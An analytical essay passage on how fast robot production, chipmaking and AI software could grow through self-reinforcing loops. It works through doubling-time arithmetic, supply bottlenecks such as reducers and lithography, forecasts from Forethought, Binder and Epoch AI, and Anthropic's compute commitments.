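Suppose robots do all the work of making robots. Let N be the number of robots, h the hours each one works in a year, and w the robot-hours needed to make one more, including its share of the factory and materials. Together the robots work Nh hours a year, which is enough to make Nh/w new robots. The stock therefore grows at the rate h/w, and:

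doubling time in years = ln 2 × w/h

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. A robot that works nearly all the time, with only short breaks for charging and repairs, might manage 8,000 hours a year. But robots also wear out. If a fifth of them fail each year, the growth rate falls to h/w − 0.2:

| Robot-hours to make one robot (w) | Doubling time without wear | Doubling time if a fifth wear out each year |
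|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 20,000 | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 40,000 | 3.5 years | No growth |

Wear hardly matters when robots are quick to make. At 40,000 hours, though, the robots can only just replace the ones that fail.

The factory's share of w rises with the growth rate, because a fast-growing stock of robots needs new factories long before the old ones wear out. Suppose making a robot takes 2,000 hours apart from the factory, and a factory takes 10 million robot-hours to build and produces 10,000 robots a year. If factories took no work to build, the growth rate would be 4 a year. Building them adds 1,000g hours per robot, where g is the annual growth rate, so w = 2,000 + 1,000g. Setting g equal to 8,000/w gives g = 2 and w = 4,000. Building the factories therefore lengthens the doubling time from about two months to about four.

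Suppose every robot needs k units of a part that the robots can't make, and outside suppliers deliver M units a year. The robots then can't make more than M/k new robots a year. If M grows at a steady rate, the stock of robots can't grow faster than that rate in the long run. If M grew by 30% a year, as ASML plans for its lithography machines, the stock of robots would eventually double only every 2.6 years, even if the robots could otherwise double their numbers in two months.

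If the supply of parts didn't grow, the number of robots would eventually stop growing too. If there were enough parts for a million new robots a year and a fifth of all robots wore out each year, the total would level off at five million. A design that needed half as many parts per robot would raise that to ten million, but growth would stop again there. A stockpile of parts would only delay the point at which growth stopped.

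This is a strong argument that a fast robot loop must include its scarcest parts. But it doesn't follow that robots must make those parts, because people could keep making them if they expanded production fast enough.

### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Forethought estimates could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots and other machines do all physical work, including making more robots. In the third, nanotechnology provides extremely small machines that build things and can copy themselves faster than large ones.

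The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought expects the second stage to start with a doubling time of about a year, although its appendix also mentions a few years. Its main estimate is based on American manufacturers, which add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of those buildings and equipment. Forethought thinks that better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast.

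Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches six years but never reaches it. Physical limits would end this acceleration before then, as they would for software when r is above 1.

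The speed-up depends on robots or factories improving with each round. Robots that only copied an unchanging design would keep doubling once a year, which would still multiply their number by about a thousand in ten years. So self-copying hardware could transform industry without improving itself, but improvement would make a large difference after the first few doublings.

Forethought uses animals as a guide to the maximum speed at which robots could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is weak because a fly's food already contains many of the complicated molecules it needs. In that respect, a fly is more like von Neumann's machine, which builds copies of itself from ready-made parts, than like a robot that starts with ore.

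Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts with American government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He replaces all workers with AI and robots, leaves other technology as it was in 2017, and calculates how fast all the industries could grow together. His longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives these doubling times:

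| Use of output | Factories at emergency wartime capacity | Factories running without a break |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Part consumed, in Binder's example | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

These figures allow for building delays, harder mining and the cost of the robots and their computing. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Putting w = 1,000 into the formula would give a doubling time of about a month. Binder's doubling times are much longer because the robots also need machine tools, power stations, mines and buildings, and all of these have to double as well.

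The doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services for that, and Binder expects its total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That is fair, since Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work. His calculation is most useful as a reply to people who accept that assumption and still expect growth of a few per cent a year.

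### Chips, raw materials, energy and regulation

Some readers of Binder's work suspected that advanced chips would hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that industry could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. But chips' small share doesn't rule out a bottleneck, for the same reason that closure by weight doesn't. Binder's model does require chips in fixed proportions, so the modeled economy can't do without them. However, it groups advanced chip factories with simpler ones and assumes an average delay of six months for buildings. That corresponds to about a year of construction, much less than a new fab needs. Binder acknowledged that one of his larger categories might contain a hidden bottleneck.

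Raw materials are a more general worry. One of Forethought's readers objected that robots need materials to build factories, and that a surge in demand would raise the price of materials and energy. Forethought argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more efficiently. Another reader replied that people spent most of history close to the limit of what their land could support. Recent history is more encouraging, but the economy took decades to double during that time.

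Binder's estimates for individual metals are better evidence. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper on average, down from about 2% in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper and need about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper. That would slow overall growth only a little, because mining accounts for about 1% of output. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more plentiful. Oil is harder to deal with, because building four times today's stock of factories and equipment would use up most of the remaining reserves.

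Solar power could replace oil and other fuels, but making panels takes energy. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, the number of panels can't double in less than about eight months, even if all their output goes into making more. This follows from the robot formula, with a year's energy in place of a year's work. One reader raised this problem in response to Forethought's forecast, and another replied that no law of physics requires the payback to take a year. Duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in days. The reply is reasonable for distant technology, but it doesn't help anyone building with today's panels. Binder finds that, at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

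Governments could also forbid or delay the build-out. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than one that didn't. To stop it, every country capable of building the robots would have to refuse indefinitely. This argument is strongest for robots made from ordinary parts. If the parts depend on a single supplier such as ASML, the few governments with power over that supplier could hold back everyone else. Export controls have already restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

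### Robot factories in 2026

Humanoid production is still small, though it is growing quickly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025, and how long production was taking to double:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
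| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

At that pace, manufacturers would make about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Denain and Rivière doubt that the trend is a reliable guide, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Few humanoids can yet do much useful work. The market for four-legged robots is better established, and customers use them for inspection and security.

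Humanoid makers often plan to build far more robots than they currently produce. Agility Robotics' RoboFab factory makes roughly 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but the company's target is 10,000. Some quoted prices are also goals, such as $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus, although Unitree already sells its small G1 for about $13,500.

Robots have long helped to make other robots. In 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory where robot arms would make more robot arms with very little human help. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected to need 100 supervisors in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary factory with the same output. That was a plan, but similar automation was already in use for machining metal. At the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, three operators and a supervisor ran a line that made parts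 for hoists and winches. By one calculation, the same output would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators.

Such comparisons cover only the work inside one factory. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. If each works 2,000 hours a year and the factory reaches its production target, assembling a humanoid will take about 100 hours of labour. Robots that did all of that work would still depend on other factories for motors, gears, batteries and chips. Final assembly is therefore likely to be a small part of w, and a robot that can assemble another robot is far from being able to reproduce itself.

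The same figures suggest that people could expand robot production greatly without robots' help. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would require factories equivalent to about 20 copies of Tesla's Texas plant. Around 40,000 people could build them, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Building a factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes more than two years in the West. People have also expanded production of complicated machines quickly in wartime. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during the mobilisation.

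The scarcest parts at present are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs about six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. If the supply of reducers didn't grow, humanoid production would reach this limit after only five doublings from its 2025 level, which would take about two and a half years at the recent pace.

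Reducer production will probably grow, though. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips require, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges. More dexterous hands would use up some of the gain. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

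Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might be making 5 to 10 million. These forecasts assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers do the work. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up production later by building factories and making components, but only after people have put large numbers of capable robots to work.

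## How fast the combined loop could run, and which steps people could still do

Ordinary workers could probably build and run enough factories to make millions of humanoid robots a year. Machines would have to take over that work only if the rest of the loop ran too fast for people to keep up.

### Forethought's three cases

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production, and describes an intelligence explosion for each stage. In a software explosion, AI does all the research at AI companies. In an "AI-technology" explosion, AI also does the research behind better chips, while people still do the physical work of making them. In a "full-stack" explosion, AI and robots do the physical work too, including building the factories.

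Forethought estimated how likely progress would be to accelerate in each case, and how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits. It measured this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 12 orders of magnitude is a trillionfold increase.

| Case | Longest delay in a round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders |
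| AI-technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make a stock of chips | About 75% | About 18 orders |
| Full-stack | Years, to build new factories | About 90% | About 23 orders |

Each extra loop makes acceleration more likely, but also adds a longer delay.

The chances depend on whether doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output. For software, the 50% chance is based on estimates of the returns to research, r, that centre only slightly above 1.

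For chips, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. Those inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, and AI would directly multiply only the researchers' thinking. Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits. Accounting for both constraints, Forethought gives the chip technology loop about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself.

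It gives the chip production loop an 80% chance of accelerating, reasoning that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider self-improvement more promising in physical industry than in software. Even if the loop is very likely to accelerate eventually, it could take years to start doing so.

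Forethought's combined chances are judgements too. It gives a 75% chance that software or chip technology would accelerate by itself, and 90% when chip production is included. If the loops' prospects were independent, these chances would be about 83% (1 − 0.5 × 0.35) and 97%. Forethought's figures are lower, presumably because whatever held back one loop would probably affect the others.

The 90% also assumes that machines can already do every job in chipmaking, and it leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chance of a full-stack explosion is lower. Someone who gave a 50% chance that machines would reach that point by a certain date, and a 50% chance that governments would then let them proceed, would put the overall chance at about 22%.

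### How far away the physical limits are

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare AI training with human learning to estimate how much software could improve. They put a lifetime of human learning at the equivalent of 10^24 operations, and the training of a future model, which they call GPT-6, at 10^29. If an operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by five orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a person.

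Software could probably do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, often learn from poor material, and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. Davidson and colleagues think that removing these handicaps could add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. That makes 9 to 17 in total, with a midpoint of 13.

The summary of *Three Types* gives 13 orders of magnitude for software, while the body gives 12. This tenfold difference hardly matters compared with a range spanning a factor of 100 million.

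The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If AI reached the level of the best human researchers with 10^27 operations, the first gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of five. Evolution may also have made infants such efficient learners that there is less room to improve on the brain's learning efficiency than Davidson and colleagues suppose.

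For chips, the limit comes from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer loses eight bits, or about ten with the intermediate steps. A chip that erases information could therefore do at most:

3 × 10^20 / 10 = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

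Current chips reach about 10^13, which leaves room for roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. The present kind of chip could improve only about 200-fold, or 2.3 orders, and the rest would need a different technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

Davidson and colleagues estimate the limit on chip production from the available energy. They put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% in early 2025 and suppose that it could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together these increases would allow 300,000 times as much power for chips, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing the sun's entire output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. The estimate depends on someone being able to make enough chips to use the power.

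Forethought also measures the remaining room for progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far, software could provide about four more such jumps, better chips about two, and more chips on Earth about two. By this rough measure, half of the remaining progress needs no new hardware. Even at the recent pace of about tenfold a year, software would take 12 years to improve by the 12 orders of magnitude available to it.

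### Why the length of a round matters

If each round of improvement multiplies performance by g and takes T years, performance grows by a factor of g^(1/T) a year. Some invented examples show how much T matters:

| Gain per round | Length of a round | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | 8.9 times |
| 2 times | 8.5 months | 2.7 times |
| 2 times | 17 months | 1.6 times |
| 2 times | 4 years | 1.2 times |

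A team that improves its software by 20% every month makes it about 22 times as good in 17 months. A team that doubles its chip's performance every 17 months would have to make each chip about 22 times as good as the last to keep up.

Seventeen months is a plausible length for a chip cycle. It allows nine months for detailed design, as with OpenAI's Jalapeño, and eight for making the masks and wafers, packaging, testing and installation. Suppose AI cuts the design work to half a month. Amdahl's law applies to a project's schedule just as it does to a processor. Design takes up a share p = 9/17 of the time and becomes s = 18 times faster, so:

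speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) = 1 / (8/17 + 1/34) = 2

The cycle shrinks only by half, to 8.5 months. Even if design were instant, the other steps would still take eight months. Making the whole cycle ten times as fast would also require cutting those eight months to about five weeks, but an advanced wafer now spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines this delay more generally and calls the time for one trip around the loop its "generation time". Many models of self-improvement, including the growth model used for software earlier, let each gain feed back immediately. When r is above 1, they produce a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time is fixed, because a finite period then contains only a finite number of rounds.

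Progress could still be very fast. If a new generation of chips arrives every year and the improvement factor doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, the chips after five years are about 33,000 times as good as at the start. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Ord expects such growth to end when the generation time can't get any shorter. The minimum for software might be the time needed to adjust a trained model, while the minimum for chips includes the time needed to physically process wafers.

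Forethought thinks each loop can run faster than its slowest part. Existing factories can often start making a new NVIDIA chip design without delay, whereas a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first. AI would speed up the quick parts first, and that progress could help shorten the slow ones. Forethought also thinks some of the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes only a small part of the progress.

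As a theoretical extreme, Forethought considers effective compute doubling every day, about 100 times as fast as it has grown recently. Companies can already make and test some adjustments to a trained model in a day. For chips, Forethought again points to fruit flies, whose brains multiply as fast as the flies do. But unlike a chip, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

### A model with gain, difficulty and delay

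Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts these influences into one model. The quantity that decides whether improvements build on one another is:

R = χ × a / σ

The gain a measures how much improvements in AI would raise the productivity of AI research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The difficulty σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

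If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential gain gets through, R is 0.75. If better testing lets 90% of the gain through, R rises to 1.35, even though the AI is no more capable. People can remain part of such a loop as long as they check and use AI's contributions efficiently.

However productive the research is, the delay τ (tau) limits an extra gain's growth rate to ln R / τ, which means multiplying by R once every τ. With an R of 1.5, a half-year software round allows growth by a factor of up to 2.25 a year, while a chip round of a year and a half allows a factor of only about 1.3. More spending can bring a loop closer to this maximum, but only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise it.

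Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a half-year delay. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means broad competence here, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means much higher performance on the same tasks:

| Recursive gain (a) | Years until AGI | Years until ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

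Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and, since nobody has measured a, chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts and are less informative than the overall pattern. Strong feedback shortens the wait for AGI but shortens the step from AGI to ASI far more, from 72 years to less than six months. Even in the fastest case, R eventually falls below 1 as the remaining improvements get harder, unless a new scientific idea makes more improvements possible.

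These runs assume that hardware keeps up. In a separate test, Burtsev supposed that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, after allowing for more efficient software, and that the available computing power grows by about 28% a year. With a gain of 3, software takes about 12 years to go from AGI to ASI. If, when AGI arrives, the world has eight times as much computing power as AGI needs, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, the formula implies that ASI arrives about four years later.

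A faster software loop makes the hardware problem worse. With a gain of 15, software is ready for ASI in less than six months. Even with eight times the computing that AGI needs, the world would take about ten years to accumulate the 100 times that ASI is assumed to need. A much smaller factor would remove most of the delay, but the example shows how a fast software explosion could create a need for faster hardware production where a slower one would not.

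Burtsev's model also implies that two companies could together sustain a loop that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each company turns an improvement into 0.6 of a further improvement of its own and 0.5 of one at the other company. The combined loop then has an R of 1.1. An AI company and a chipmaker might strengthen each other this way without either owning the whole loop.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar threshold and use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to estimate how close AI research is to it. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has risen recently. By this rough calculation, the feedback was not yet strong enough in September 2026,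 but it might be soon.

### Gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios

Forethought describes three ways the loops might combine and finds all of them fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to make progress accelerate, so it accelerates only through the full-stack loop. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In this case, the forecast that AI needs self-improving hardware would be right.

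In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows, and the hardware loops take over, slowly at first. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that the hardware loops start fast, before anyone notices software slowing.

Different people would also gain power in each scenario. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States. Better chips would require cooperation from suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also depend on mines, power stations and construction, which might favour China and the Gulf states. More governments would also be able to slow it down.

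### Which steps machines would have to do

A loop can run quickly with people in it if they add little delay and there are enough of them. Suppose every round needs two weeks of human checks and approval:

| Time for the rest of the round | Total with human approval | Share spent on approval |
|---|---|---|
| 72 weeks | 74 weeks | 3% |
| 24 weeks | 26 weeks | 8% |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 50% |

Automating the approval would barely speed up a chip project that takes 17 months, but it would double the speed of a software project that otherwise takes two weeks. A company might therefore have good reason to take people out of a software loop while leaving them in charge of tape-out, where a mistake can cost tens of millions of dollars.

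The number of people matters more for physical work. If ten installation teams can equip ten factories at once, an eleventh factory has to wait, even if each team works fast. A company can hire and train more teams, but that takes time, as TSMC found in Arizona. Machines would have to do the installation only if demand for factories grew faster than the number of trained people, or if wages made the work too expensive.

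Not every step in the loop needs to be automated. Carrying wafers by hand would slow a modern fab badly, and machines already carry them. Choosing what a chip is for takes little time, and people could keep doing it almost indefinitely. The hard cases are jobs such as installing and repairing machines, which are slow, need skill and have to expand along with production.

### Software first, hardware later

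One reply to the hardware argument is that software improvements might be enough to produce superhuman AI, which could then solve the hardware problems. Forethought expects a software explosion to be especially fast because physical manufacturing wouldn't limit it. Even if efficiency improved by only half of the 12 orders of magnitude it estimates, software on existing chips could become a million times as efficient.

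If this reply is right, AI progress need not stall without self-improving hardware. But a loop that runs on chips from human-run factories would still not meet the definition of full recursive self-improvement. Anyone who makes this argument expects AI to complete the loop later.

The reply holds only if software reaches a superhuman level before a shortage of computing power stops it, and if AI at that level is good at manufacturing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that slow growth in data could also hold software back. This is a particular risk for robots, which have to collect much of their data by moving about in the world.

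The second condition may be harder to meet. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research, from broad ones useful across the economy. An AI could become superhuman at finding better training methods, which it can test on a computer, without improving as much at working out why an etching machine ruins one wafer in fifty. The software loop might need only skill at improving training methods, but the hardware loops depend on solving problems like the etching fault.

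A broadly superhuman AI would still have to wait for some experiments, though it might need far fewer of them than human engineers do and could perhaps invent processes with fewer steps. It would also begin with the factories and robots that existed at the time. If it controlled a G1 robot, for example, each arm could still lift only about 2 kilograms, and if it designed a better fab, someone would have to build the fab before it could produce chips. For physical AI, then, superhuman intelligence would probably change when the hardware work happens and who plans it, without removing the need for that work.

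### People as the hands of the loop

AI could also do the planning while people do the physical work. It might design a factory, schedule deliveries and guide a less experienced technician through each step of an installation. Forethought estimates that AI-directed workers could raise physical output about tenfold, which suggests that production could grow a lot under this arrangement before it needed capable robots.

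If so, hardware could improve quickly without building itself. The forecast that physical automation is necessary would then be wrong, at least for the first large expansion, though progress would still depend on more and better hardware. But by definition the loop would not be full, because people would supply an input that limits the next round.

The number of workers doesn't double every year, but a shortage of them would not stop robot production until it had reached an enormous scale. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that 80,000 to 160,000 people could build and run the factories for ten million humanoids a year. If production doubled every year for ten years with no gain in productivity, the factories would need 80 to 160 million people, and the upper figure is close to the entire American workforce. By then, the factories would be making about ten billion humanoids a year, more than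 one for every person on Earth. However, these figures leave out the people who make the components.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. Suppose people do the work that takes up a tenth of the time needed to build a fab, and machines do the rest instantly. By Amdahl's law, the project can't go more than ten times as fast unless the people also speed up. They need sleep, training and safe working conditions, and some tasks don't go faster with a larger crew. People could therefore support a loop in which factories double every few years, and perhaps every year, but not Forethought's more extreme doubling times of days or weeks.

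### Buying the chips

AI companies could instead use the revenue from a better model to buy more chips, which would help them produce a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their analysis because it could ease a shortage of computing power even if AI did none of the work in chip factories.

Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Some of the money may never be paid, because when the total stood at $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion of it was conditional or could be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

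The purchases are also physically large. Anthropic has agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, according to its funding announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean investor. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, ten gigawatts could power about five million chips.

Revenue covers much of the cost. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. After its other expenses, the company made an operating profit of $974 million, which could have paid for about 17% more computing in the next quarter.

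Revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed its short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due over the following 12 months. Anthropic therefore needs further growth or investors' money to keep expanding, though it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to draw on.

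If developers can buy enough hardware, the forecast that AI needs *self-improving* hardware is wrong. The milder forecast that AI needs more hardware could still be right, and Anthropic's spending supports it. Its prospectus says that its ability to develop better models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities" of specialised computing. A loop that relies on bought chips, like one that relies on human labour, is by definition not full recursive self-improvement, because other people's factories still supply an essential input.

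The main weakness of relying on the market is that more spending doesn't immediately produce more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose a 10% rise in AI capability brings a company 10% more revenue, and the company spends all of it on computing. If chip factories are already full, the extra spending mostly raises prices or takes chips from competitors. That company's loop may speed up, but for the industry, the strength of the link from spending to total chip supply is close to zero, and so is the strength of the loop.

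Forlini notes that Anthropic buys much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. The prospectus warns that these suppliers could put their own needs first. Higher prices encourage chipmakers to expand, as TSMC and ASML are doing, but the new capacity takes years to arrive.

Buyers also have to commit before they know how much computing they'll need. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company that orders too little may lose customers, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned for growth near the tenth percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still meet its obligations in a bad year. If software suddenly began to improve several times as fast, the company would have the computing it had ordered years earlier based on a cautious forecast, plus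 whatever it could buy at short notice.
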